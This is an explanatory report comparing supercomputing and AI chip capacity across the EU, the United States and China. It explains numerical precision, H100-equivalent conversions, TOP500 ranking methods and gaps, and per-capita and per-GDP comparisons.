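# Supercomputing and semiconductor capacity in the EU, the United States and China, and what it means for AI

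## Supercomputers, AI chips and the three regions compared

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). The term can refer to a stock of hardware or to a number of operations performed. Nearly all compute comes from specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that very few companies can design or manufacture. The United States has most of the world's stock, China is a distant second, and the European Union is further behind still. All three treat their share as a matter of policy. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China, China funds its own chip industry, and the EU is helping to finance large computing centres.

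Measuring such a share takes some care, as an imaginary but ordinary data centre outside Dublin shows. An American cloud company owns it and has filled it with 10,000 B300 chips, which Nvidia designs in California and TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. The site's computing power depends on the kind of arithmetic being measured, and whether that power counts as Irish, American or something else depends on the purpose of the measurement.

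### Operations per second, and how many bits

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number a machine can do each second. An ordinary processor, a CPU, works through a few streams of instructions and finishes each step quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the ancestor of many AI chips, performs the same step on thousands of numbers at once. According to a University of Illinois course text, everyday apps would seem very slow on a GPU, which responds less quickly but does more work in total. That tradeoff suits AI, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices).

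A speed in FLOP/s means little unless the reader knows how many bits each number uses. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant digits, while a 4-bit number has only 16 possible bit patterns. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) describes a 4-bit format with one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, which can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

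Numbers like those are too imprecise for weather forecasting. A simulation advances in small steps, each starting from the results of the one before, so rounding errors carry over from step to step. Many of the equations also magnify errors, by an amount measured by the condition number. A common rule of thumb is that a calculation with a condition number of 10ᵏ loses about k digits of accuracy. At 10¹⁰, a 64-bit calculation still has about six good digits, while a 16-bit calculation, which starts with about three, has none. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) profiles 64-bit programs from fields as varied as reactor physics, heat conduction, fluid dynamics and molecular dynamics.

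AI can tolerate lower numerical precision. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Each output depends on sums over thousands of them, and small rounding errors tend to cancel. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Common AI formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 16 and now to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go lower.

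Chip designers have shifted towards the low-precision arithmetic that AI customers pay for. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) compares two recent Nvidia models. The B200 could do about 40 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits. The B300 does only about 1.2 trillion at 64 bits, but 5,000 trillion at 8 bits and 10,000 trillion at 4. The Dublin site is therefore rated at 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 8 bits and 1.2 × 10¹⁶ at 64. Exascale, long the target of national supercomputing programmes, is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on Linpack, a test that times the solution of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The site's rated speed is fifty times that number at 8 bits, but only about a hundredth of it at 64 bits.

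Real machines show a milder version of the same split. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku are close on Linpack, at 5.6 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). At 8-bit precision, Eagle is almost seven times as fast because Fugaku has no GPUs or similar chips.

Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, thinks the loss of 64-bit circuits matters less than it seems, because software can imitate them. His preferred method scales each 64-bit number to a whole number, divides it by a dozen or so small integers and keeps only the remainders. It then multiplies those remainders on the fast 8-bit circuits and reconstructs the full product from the results. He estimates that a B300 could reach at most about 135 trillion FLOP/s this way, roughly a hundred times its native 64-bit speed.

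Świrydowicz and colleagues, who work for Nvidia's rival AMD, tested the method and are much less impressed. It gave accurate products in ordinary cases, but it took up to three times the memory and lost accuracy when the entries of a matrix differed widely in size. It also helps only programs that mostly multiply large, dense matrices, which they estimate make up less than a tenth of scientific computing. The test is not neutral, because AMD has a commercial interest in 64-bit hardware. Still, they measured their speeds, while Matsuoka's are mostly projections from a model. He also concedes that the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which is widely used in simulation, runs well below full speed in software. For now, the number of AI chips in a country is a poor guide to how much simulation it can do.

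### Training, inference and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip has one or more processor dies at its centre, which are pieces of silicon that hold the arithmetic circuits. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the dies supply them with data. HBM is the most expensive component, according to Epoch AI. The package is the base that holds the dies, the memory and the very fine wiring between them.

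These chips are used for training and inference. Training produces a model from data. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* describes how the system reads tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts the next one, checks the prediction against the right answer and adjusts itself, trillions of times. All the chips work on one model, so they must exchange results constantly, and a slow network leaves them idle. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' requests, which can be unrelated to one another.

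Inference also depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory. To produce a token for a single request, the processor must read the parameters it needs from memory, and with 8-bit parameters it does about two operations per byte. A B300 can read 8 trillion bytes and perform 5,000 trillion operations a second, so it would need more than 600 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Operators get closer to that by processing hundreds of requests together, so that they share one read of the parameters, but each user then waits longer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models this trade-off between cost and speed, accounting for limits on arithmetic, memory, network bandwidth and latency.

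Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is not much use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia model that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for the H100)

The H100 is rated at about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. One of Google's TPUv7 chips is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s and a B300 to about 2.5, so the Dublin site equals about 25,000 H100s. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100. Its totals for Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese design of 2025, imply that each chip equals a little under 0.8 H100s. This last figure is less certain, because Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for the 910C and the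 paper assumes it is double the 16-bit rating.

Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because it rests on paper specifications. The organisation has since built an index for inference that also takes in memory and communication between chips. By that index, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. H100-equivalents thus understate how much the newer hardware has added for that kind of work. They can overstate what it adds for simulation, since a B300 counts as two and a half H100s but can have as little as a fiftieth of an H100's native 64-bit performance.

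### Supercomputers, AI clusters and cloud data centres

Three kinds of facility hold most of this hardware. The hyperscalers in the table are the largest data-centre companies, which in the United States are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

| | Scientific supercomputer | AI cluster | Ordinary cloud data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Simulation and other research | Training and running AI models | Websites, email, business software |
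| Usual owner | Government or university | Hyperscaler or AI company | Cloud company |
| Chips | CPUs, often with GPUs that are strong at 64 bits | AI chips | Mostly CPUs |
| Network | Fast, so that the whole machine can work on one problem | Fast, joining up to hundreds of thousands of chips | Ordinary, since most jobs are small and independent |

The Dublin site is an AI cluster because of its wiring as much as its chips. In a current Nvidia rack, 72 GPUs share such fast links that Microsoft describes the rack as operating like one giant accelerator, and further networks connect the racks. Some owners leave out the expensive part of the network. Epoch AI notes that certain GPU clusters lack the network needed for the most demanding AI work, even though their chips could do it.

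A rack packed this closely with chips draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 in a data centre without AI, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and it needs liquid cooling because air cannot carry off the heat. The Dublin company would have about 140 racks, drawing at least 14 megawatts. That is slightly more than the 13 megawatts needed by Summit, the US government machine that led the world in AI performance in January 2019. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which needed about 300 megawatts.

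Pilz and colleagues, who call such clusters "AI supercomputers", traced the change in ownership behind those figures. Companies held less than 40% of the performance in their dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world total, but governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the real shift was probably larger. Companies' higher spending explains most of the shift. The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, while the most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each.

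El Capitan also shows that the columns of the table overlap. It is a scientific supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and it runs on about 44,000 AMD chips that combine strong 64-bit performance with low-precision arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues therefore count it as an AI machine too, with 22% of Colossus's performance.

### Four meanings of a country's capacity

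Suppose the Dublin company rents half of its chips to a German carmaker and half to an AI developer in San Francisco. All 25,000 H100-equivalents are physically in Ireland, and so in the EU. Their location matters legally because a state has authority over what happens on its territory. Irish officials can inspect the building, and EU rules apply inside it.

In the company's accounts, the same chips are American. States also claim authority over their citizens and companies abroad. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) gives the example of the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the servers are in another country. Such overlapping claims are widespread. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), Richardson, Yi and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects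 outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value. The estimate is rough because they used investment value as a stand-in for computing power and could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. They also caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates.

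The carmaker may not care where the chips are or who owns them, so long as it can rent what it needs. Distance hardly limits it. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel the 10,000 kilometres from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes some ten seconds to write a long answer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies. Its ownership figures for China exclude whatever Chinese firms rent abroad. Firms can use rented capacity as they would their own, but only for as long as the contract and the law allow.

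A country can own AI chips without being able to make them. Neither Ireland nor Germany could have produced the B300s. The United States designed them but relied on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which depend on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. So the EU owns rather few AI chips but has a company that nobody can do without. The ability to make chips matters little for how much AI a country can run this year, but it matters a good deal for whether the country can replace or enlarge its stock if others stop selling.

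### Where the regions begin and end

European totals include countries outside the 27-member EU. For example, when Microsoft presented its new AI sites in September 2025, the two European ones were at Narvik in Norway and Loughton in the United Kingdom, so they count towards a European total but not an EU one. The British share matters most because the United Kingdom was long one of Europe's main supercomputing powers and many older data series include it.

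Unless a figure is marked otherwise, "China" means the mainland. Beijing claims Taiwan, but the island has its own government and export rules, and Beijing does not control its chip factories. Hong Kong is part of China, but statisticians count it in different ways. Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters groups it with the mainland, while trade figures usually list it separately. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* summarises figures from the insurer Allianz Trade that put China's share of the world's AI-related exports at 18%, Taiwan's at 12% and Hong Kong's at 11%. Counting all three as China would more than double its share, to 41%.

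Taiwan, South Korea and Japan matter to a comparison of the EU, the United States and China because much of the hardware starts there. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Two of the three main producers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean; the other, Micron, is American. Japan supplies materials and equipment to chip factories around the world, and its Fugaku supercomputer is one of the fastest scientific machines outside the United States. The American lead in AI chips depends on Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, as does much of the hardware that China and the EU have been able to buy.

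## How supercomputers are counted and ranked

Most comparisons of national supercomputing power start from the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest machines whose owners or makers submit a test result. It began in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim. The compilers made a second list later that year, found it useful to compare the two, and carried on. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), they have published a new edition every June and November since. The test uses 64-bit arithmetic, so the results are much more relevant to simulation than to AI, though people cite them for both.

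### From submission to rank

Participation in the TOP500 list is voluntary. The owner of a machine runs the Linpack test on it and submits the speed, along with details of the hardware. Sometimes the supplier submits instead, and the compilers then ask it for a contact at the site so that they can check the information. TOP500 also limits the machines that a vendor may list at its own premises to 5% of that vendor's total performance, because the statistics are meant to describe the market.

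Linpack sets the machine n linear equations with n unknowns and times the solution. The method is close to the one pupils learn at school. The program uses the first equation to remove the first unknown from all the others, then the second equation to remove the second unknown from those below it, and so on until the last equation has a single unknown. Then it works back up through the equations to find the rest. With m equations still to go, one elimination step changes about m² coefficients, and each change takes a multiplication and a subtraction, so the step costs about 2m² operations. Adding up 2m² for every m from n down to 1 gives about 2n³/3. The machine's score, Rmax, is therefore

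Rmax ≈ (2n³ ÷ 3) ÷ running time in seconds

Owners choose n themselves and pick a large value. The amount of arithmetic grows with n³ but the table of coefficients grows only with n², so with a larger n the processors do more calculations on each number they fetch, and the score rises until the memory is full.

LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the list since June 2026, solved a problem with n = 37,647,359, according to the data file that Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) publish with the June list. At eight bytes per coefficient, the table of coefficients takes up about 11 petabytes (11 million gigabytes). The specifications in *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026) imply that the machine has about 13 petabytes of memory, so the problem nearly filled it. Solving it takes about 3.56 × 10²² operations. At LineShine's score of 2.198 exaflop/s (one exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), the run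 lasted about four and a half hours. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, solved a smaller problem in a little over an hour and a half.

The list also gives each machine's theoretical peak, or Rpeak, which is calculated by multiplying the number of cores by the advertised clock rate and by the operations each core can do per clock cycle. For LineShine that is 13,789,440 × 1.55 billion × 128, or 2.736 exaflop/s. Real programs fall short of the peak because processors spend some time waiting for data from memory or from one another. LineShine reached 80% of its peak, El Capitan 64% and Aurora, another American machine, only 51%. The compilers rank machines by Rmax and use Rpeak only to break ties. If they ranked by Rpeak, El Capitan would still be first, at 2.821 exaflop/s.

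### Entries and shares in 2026

The United States had 163 entries in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500. China had 18, which put it seventh, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). EU totals are harder to find because reports tend to group the EU with its neighbours. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) lists about 154 entries for Europe, including the United Kingdom, in June, compared with 162 for the United States, 44 for Japan, 41 for Germany and 30 for China.

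Performance is much more concentrated than entries. The machines on the June list have a combined performance of 18.73 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and the top 20 account for 63% of that.

| June 2026 | Entries | Machines in the top 20 | Share of the list's Rmax from those machines | Estimated share from all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 162 | 7 | 28% | about 40% |
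| EU-27 | fewer than 154 | 7 | 16% | 16 to 27% |
| China | 30 | 1 | 12% | about 14% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes a region's remaining machines are of average size for ranks 21 to 500, about 0.014 exaflop/s. The upper figure for the EU is certainly too high, because it counts all other European entries as EU machines and some of them are British.

LineShine alone accounts for China's 12% in the table. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) reports that China had 40 entries in the previous edition, in November 2025, and that the fastest was Sunway TaihuLight at 0.093 exaflop/s. By June China had lost a quarter of those entries but gained LineShine, which is about 24 times as fast as TaihuLight. China's supercomputing capacity on the list therefore grew even though its number of entries fell, and LineShine supplied well over half of the growth in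 the whole list's performance between the two editions. The entry count was misleading again, to a lesser degree, in November 2026, when China's entries dropped from 30 to 18 but LineShine still made up 11% of the list's total performance, which ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives as 19.57 exaflop/s.

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, reached 1.000 exaflop/s in November 2025, becoming the first listed exascale machine outside the United States, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). Yet Cozma points out that Italy now has more listed computing power than Germany or any other European country. Italy's lead comes from Eni, an oil and gas company whose two machines rank sixth and eighth and provide about a third of the performance of the EU's seven leading systems. A second publicly funded European exascale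 system, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

All these figures assign a supercomputer to the country where it is located. Maximus-02, which ranked 18th in June, counts as American because it is in Buffalo, New York, although its owner, Core42, is an Abu Dhabi company.

### China's rise, silence and return

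China had 8% of the entries on the TOP500 list in 2010 and the United States had 55%, according to the National Science Board's *Trends in High Performance Computing* (2022). By November 2018 China had 227 of the 500 entries, while the American count had fallen to 109, its lowest ever. The United States still had a larger share of the list's total performance, 38% to China's 31%, as CDRinfo reported at the time. A year later the gap had narrowed slightly, to 37.8% against 31.9%, and the average American entry was still more than twice as fast as the average Chinese one.

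Even China's share of performance at that time probably overstated its scientific computing capacity. Linpack will run on almost any large group of servers, including those normally used to host websites. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, excludes a large group of machines at cloud and telecom companies, mainly Chinese ones, because he says they do no real scientific computing and "everyone knows it". It is unclear how many of the 227 were of that kind, but they make the peak of 2018 and 2019 a poor baseline for measuring later changes.

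China then largely stopped submitting. Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang's Gift Could Change the Game* (2025) links this to worsening relations with the United States and to American restrictions on sales of processors to China. This is the usual explanation and it fits the timing, but it is an inference by outsiders. The date when submissions stopped is also less clear than some accounts suggest. Cozma calls LineShine the first Chinese submission in nine years, yet China's count rose from 219 to 227 during 2019, which could hardly have happened without new entries.

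If a country submits no new machines, its existing ones fall down the list even if it switches none of them off. Each edition adds faster machines, which push the slowest below 500th place and raise the threshold for inclusion. That threshold was 2.86 petaflop/s (thousandths of an exaflop/s) in November 2026, up 7% in six months. China had 173 entries in 2021, 47 in June 2025 and 18 by November 2026. The latest edition had only 27 new machines, a record low. At least one was Chinese, a cloud system that China Telecom built with Chinese processors and accelerators, so at least 13 of the 27 machines displaced must also have been Chinese.

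The American share, by contrast, rose from 38% to 53.6%, the June 2024 figure given in Asia Business Daily's *Korea's Supercomputer Performance Steps Back While Others Leap Forward*. Some of that rise was real, because the United States had installed Frontier and Aurora, two very large government machines. But some of it came from the missing Chinese results, and the two effects can't be separated using the list alone.

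LineShine ended China's silence in June 2026, becoming the first Chinese system to lead the TOP500 since TaihuLight in 2017. It is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, which according to Morgan designed its processor with Huawei. It has no GPUs, only about 45,000 CPUs with 304 working cores each. Why China disclosed this machine is unknown. It runs on Chinese processors, so China had little to fear from American suppliers, but that cannot be the whole reason, because OceanLight, an older Chinese exascale machine, also runs on Chinese processors and has never appeared on the list. In November TOP500 (2026) noted that China had reported no other big system.

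### The same machines on other tests

Computers run Linpack unusually fast because a processor can reuse large blocks of its numbers many times, whereas most simulations keep fetching new data and do little with each piece. The TOP500 team therefore also publishes results for a test called HPCG, which imitates that pattern. Computers are much slower on HPCG. LineShine reaches 0.022 exaflop/s, or 1% of its Linpack score, and El Capitan does about as badly. Japan's Fugaku, which is six years old and only ninth on Linpack, ranks third on HPCG.

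LineShine also leads on HPCG, so its first place looks deserved for scientific work. Critics said that earlier top-ranked Chinese machines did well on Linpack and little else, but Cozma says that LineShine is no such "LINPACK-special".

A third test, HPL-MxP, gives some idea of how AI workloads differ. It poses the same kind of equations as Linpack but lets the machine do most of the work at low precision. For example, the program can first carry out the elimination with 16-bit numbers to get a rough answer. It then puts that answer back into the original equations in 64-bit arithmetic, calculates how far off each equation is, and solves for a correction using the low-precision results it already has. A few rounds make the answer as accurate as an ordinary Linpack solution. The elimination takes on the order of n³ operations and each correction only n², so nearly all the arithmetic runs on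 the fast low-precision circuits. The score is still based on 2n³/3 operations, but the time is much shorter.

| June 2026 | Country | Linpack rank | Linpack (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 1 | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6× |
| El Capitan | United States | 2 | 1.809 | 16.7 | about 9× |
| Frontier | United States | 3 | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4× |
| Aurora | United States | 4 | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5× |
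| JUPITER | Germany | 5 | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9× |
| CHIE-4 | Japan | 21 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4× |

CHIE-4 belongs to SoftBank, a Japanese technology company, and its core count corresponds to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on Linpack but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP. Using the TOP500 to estimate AI capacity would therefore overrate LineShine relative to CHIE-4 by a factor of nearly seven, because LineShine's CPUs have no dedicated low-precision circuits and SoftBank's chips have a great many. Europe's JUPITER has less than half of LineShine's Linpack speed and draws 16 megawatts to LineShine's 42, but their HPL-MxP scores are the same to three digits.

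HPL-MxP is still not a test of AI, because it produces a 64-bit answer, which no AI developer needs, and has nothing like the constant reading of parameters that slows inference. A ratio of 2.4 to 1 is closer to the truth than 16 to 1, but the actual ratio for training a model could be quite different from both.

With the newest chips the ranking can turn upside down. Take the imaginary data centre outside Dublin, with its 10,000 B300s. Their theoretical peak at 64 bits is 0.012 exaflop/s, so at ordinary efficiency the site would come somewhere around 200th. Maximus-02 reached 0.156 exaflop/s, and its core count implies only about 5,100 H200s, an older Nvidia model with the same arithmetic speed as the H100. The Dublin site has almost five times as much AI computing power in H100-equivalents, yet its Linpack score would be less than a tenth as high. (Matsuoka's software method would raise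 the score, if his projections hold.)

### Machines that never appear

Most of the world's large AI clusters are missing from the list. Cozma asks why it omits Colossus 2, an xAI site with more than 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips. This is mostly because its owner has no reason to submit a score. A Linpack run takes a good deal of tuning and then ties up the whole machine for hours, and the result is a poor guide to how the machine performs on the work that customers pay for. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the test as a distraction for the owners of private clusters. According to The Next Platform (2025), some owners run Linpack to check newly installed equipment but never submit the score.

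Colossus 2's likely rank is hard to estimate because Blackwell chips include both the B200 and the B300, which is far slower at 64-bit calculations. If all 550,000 of its chips were B200s, their peak would be 22 exaflop/s, more than the measured total of the TOP500. If they were all B300s, it would be about 0.66 exaflop/s, not much above the peak of Eni's older machine in eighth place. The two versions of the cluster would be nearly equal for AI.

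Companies also own less than a fifth of the performance of the top 20 systems in the June TOP500, compared with about 80% in Pilz and colleagues' dataset of AI supercomputers. The list's total performance rose by 31% between November 2025 and November 2026, or 16% without LineShine, while Epoch AI's estimate of the world's 8-bit AI compute grew 2.6 times in a year. Anyone who uses the TOP500 to measure AI capacity will miss most of the build-up of the past few years, which has been mostly American.

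Undisclosed Chinese machines cause an error in the opposite direction. Morgan knows of two at exascale, OceanLight in Qingdao, with a peak of about 1.5 exaflop/s, and Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou, with a peak of 2.05, and strongly suspects there are several more. If those two reached two-thirds of their peak speeds on Linpack, they would roughly double China's listed performance. China would still be behind the United States, but by a much smaller margin than the list shows. Both are scientific machines, so their absence distorts the comparison of simulation capacity more than that of AI capacity.

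Governments also have computers for code-breaking and other intelligence work that they do not discuss, and outsiders do not know how many there are or how fast they run. Some machines used for secret work are publicly documented. El Capitan exists largely for the American nuclear weapons programme, and its owner publishes its speed, memory, problem size and power draw. But outsiders cannot rule out a large classified machine in any of the three regions, and it would not appear on a list that relies on voluntary submissions.

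### Why the list is still useful

Replacing Linpack with a test closer to AI would not fix the main problem, because companies that decline to submit a Linpack score could decline to submit any other. Asia Business Daily reported that speakers at SC25, the main supercomputing conference of 2025, suggested the field needs new measures for AI performance. One such test, HPL-MxP, already exists, and SoftBank and Eni are the only companies in its June top ten.

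Switching to another measure would also mean losing a long record of comparable results. The compilers have used the same basic method since 1993, so a result from 2010 and one from 2026 measure the same thing, whatever chips the machines contain. H100-equivalents have no such history, and a future change in the preferred number format could make today's figures hard to compare with later ones. Morgan relies on the thirty-year record to show that supercomputer performance no longer doubles every two years, and blames budgets more than technology.

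Linpack scores also have the advantage of being measured, while totals in H100-equivalents rest on manufacturers' ratings and estimated chip counts. In a Linpack test, the whole machine works on one problem, often for hours, with its processors, memory and network running together. Rated and measured performance can differ widely. Aurora's theoretical peak is 61% higher than JUPITER's, but its Linpack score is only about 1% higher.

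Although the list misses most AI clusters, it may still affect how much governments spend on scientific supercomputers. Cozma had not expected a new leader until the next large American or Japanese machine came online, and now wonders whether LineShine will push Washington to spend more on the Department of Energy's supercomputers. Cozma reports that others at the June conference had the same thought.

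## Capacity per worker, per person and per unit of GDP

China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if the two countries had equal computing capacity, each Chinese scientist or company would have far less of it. Many comparisons therefore divide a region's capacity by its number of workers, its population or its GDP. The choice of divisor can move China from first place to last.

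### An index from January 2021

*Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2021) compared China, the EU and the United States on 31 indicators, both in total and per worker. It was written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants lighter EU regulation of technology. The report updated one from 2019 and kept the United Kingdom in the EU so that the two would be comparable. In absolute terms, the United States scored 44.6 points out of 100, China 32.0 and the EU 23.3, almost the same as in 2019. Per worker, the United States scored 58.0, and the EU was ahead of China, 24.2 to 17.8.

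Hardware accounted for 10 of the 100 points, 2 for each of five indicators.

| Indicator | China | EU with UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the world's top 15 for chip sales (2020) | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Firms in the top 10 for chip research spending (2017) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Firms designing AI chips (2020) | 29 | 14 | 62 |
| Supercomputers in the TOP500 (2020) | 214 | 91 | 113 |
| Share of the TOP500's total speed (2020) | 23% | 17% | 28% |
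| **Hardware score out of 10** | 2.3 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| **Hardware score, per worker** | 0.8 | 1.5 | 7.7 |

A region's score on each indicator is its figure divided by the sum for all three regions, multiplied by 2. China's 214 supercomputers therefore gave it 2 × 214 ÷ (214 + 91 + 113), or 1.02 points. China led on the two supercomputer indicators together, with 1.7 points to 1.4 for the United States and 0.9 for the EU. The United States led in hardware overall because of its chip companies. It got 3.8 of its 6.3 points from the sales and research indicators alone.

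Those two indicators are also the weakest part of the index, because they leave out every firm based outside the three regions. Six of the top fifteen chip sellers, including TSMC, and five of the ten biggest spenders on research were based elsewhere. The United States therefore received all the points for research, although only half of the ten biggest spenders were American. Dividing by all fifteen sellers and all ten spenders would have given the United States a hardware score of about 4.6.

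The index also counts firms regardless of size, so Nvidia and a small start-up each add one to the number of AI chip designers. No indicator covers manufacturing, although Castro and McLaughlin mention that the American share of the world's chip-making capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020. The EU's score doesn't reflect ASML's chip-making machines either.

Dividing by the number of workers reversed the order for supercomputers. China had 2.7 listed systems per 10 million workers, the EU 3.6 and the United States 6.8. (The report's text once gives 2.9 for China, but its tables and workforce data support 2.7.) The gaps in speed were wider. China had 7.3 teraflop/s (trillion FLOP/s) per 10,000 workers, the EU 16.3 and the United States 40.2.

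Excluding the United Kingdom reduces the EU's count from 91 systems to 79, but slightly raises its speed per 10,000 workers, to about 17 teraflop/s, because the UK had about 8% of the bloc's listed speed and nearly 14% of its workers. Castro and McLaughlin had expected Brexit to reduce the EU's AI capabilities per head as well as in total, but for supercomputers only the total fell.

The supercomputer indicators have become less reliable because China stopped submitting most of its machines. By a rough calculation, scoring the June 2026 list in the same way would cut China's points on these indicators from 1.7 to between 0.5 and 0.6, even though its listed speed has more than quadrupled since 2020.

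### Dividing up the 2026 list

LineShine is the fastest machine in the world, but its 2.198 exaflop/s comes to 1.6 gigaflop/s (billion FLOP/s) for each of China's about 1.4 billion residents. That is less than El Capitan's 5.3 gigaflop/s per person for 340 million Americans and JUPITER's 2.2 for the EU's 450 million people.

A region's full listed capacity is a better basis for comparing regions than one machine. The totals below use estimated shares of the June 2026 list, with a range for the EU. GDP comes from International Monetary Fund forecasts for 2026 collected in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, which imply about $32.4 trillion for the United States, $23.0 trillion for the EU and $20.9 trillion for China.

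| June 2026 | Exaflop/s | Gigaflop/s per resident | Gigaflop/s per $1 million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.20 | 1.6 | 105 |
| El Capitan (United States) | 1.81 | 5.3 | 56 |
| JUPITER (EU) | 1.00 | 2.2 | 43 |
| All listed machines, China | about 2.6 | 1.9 | 125 |
| All listed machines, United States | about 7.5 | 22 | 230 |
| All listed machines, EU | 3.0 to 5.1 | 7 to 11 | 130 to 220 |

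The United States leads on all three measures of full capacity. Its margin over China is less than 2 to 1 per unit of GDP, 3 to 1 in total and 12 to 1 per resident. With the workforces in the 2021 report, the margin per worker would be about 14 to 1, only slightly more than per resident, because a larger share of China's population works.

The November 2026 list hardly changes these ratios. According to Eastmoney's *TOP500新增28套超算*, the new machines contributed only about 5% of the list's total speed, and most of those that dropped out were old systems without GPUs. China lost a net 12 entries, but a dozen machines near the bottom of the list total only about 0.03 exaflop/s.

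Undisclosed machines matter much more. Including OceanLight and Tianhe-3A would roughly double China's listed total and give it about 240 gigaflop/s per $1 million of GDP, slightly more than the United States has on the list. China would have 3.6 gigaflop/s per resident, a sixth of the American figure. The finding that China is far behind per person is therefore fairly safe, but its place in the GDP column depends on which machines it discloses.

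An earlier calculation shows how misleading this can be. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* divides each country's share of the total speed of the November 2025 TOP500 by its share of world GDP. The ratio is 0.04 for China and 1.72 for the United States. On the June 2026 list, China's would be about 0.85, a twentyfold rise in seven months. Most of the rise came from LineShine, but the earlier figure was also too low because it included only one of China's 40 listed machines. To stay on the list, the other 39 must have had a combined speed of at least 0.1 exaflop/s, and counting that much would have doubled the ratio.

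That page needs some caution in general, because an AI model, Claude, researched and wrote it, and the human who published it did not check every number. Its total for Germany is lower than the combined total for five German machines it names.

### Researchers' access

Per-person figures are most useful for questions about access. Supercomputer centres can divide a machine's time among hundreds of research groups, so the number of applicants matters to a scientist who wants some of it. But population is only a rough proxy for the number of applicants, and using a closer proxy can change the answer.

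China ranks last in supercomputing speed per worker but first per AI researcher. Castro and McLaughlin's report lists 18,232 AI researchers in China, 43,064 in the EU including the United Kingdom, and 28,536 in the United States, all for 2017. Dividing the listed speed for 2020 by those numbers gives about 31 teraflop/s per AI researcher in China, 23 in the United States and 9.5 in the EU.

This probably makes China look better supplied than it is. Its researchers published 24,929 AI papers in 2018, more than one for each researcher counted, while the EU's published about one for every two. It seems likely that the count missed many Chinese researchers, or that the field grew quickly in the year between the two figures. In addition, many supercomputer users do no AI research. Still, the result shows that capacity per person depends on which people are counted, and that a small workforce in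 a particular field can be well supplied in a country that has little capacity per resident.

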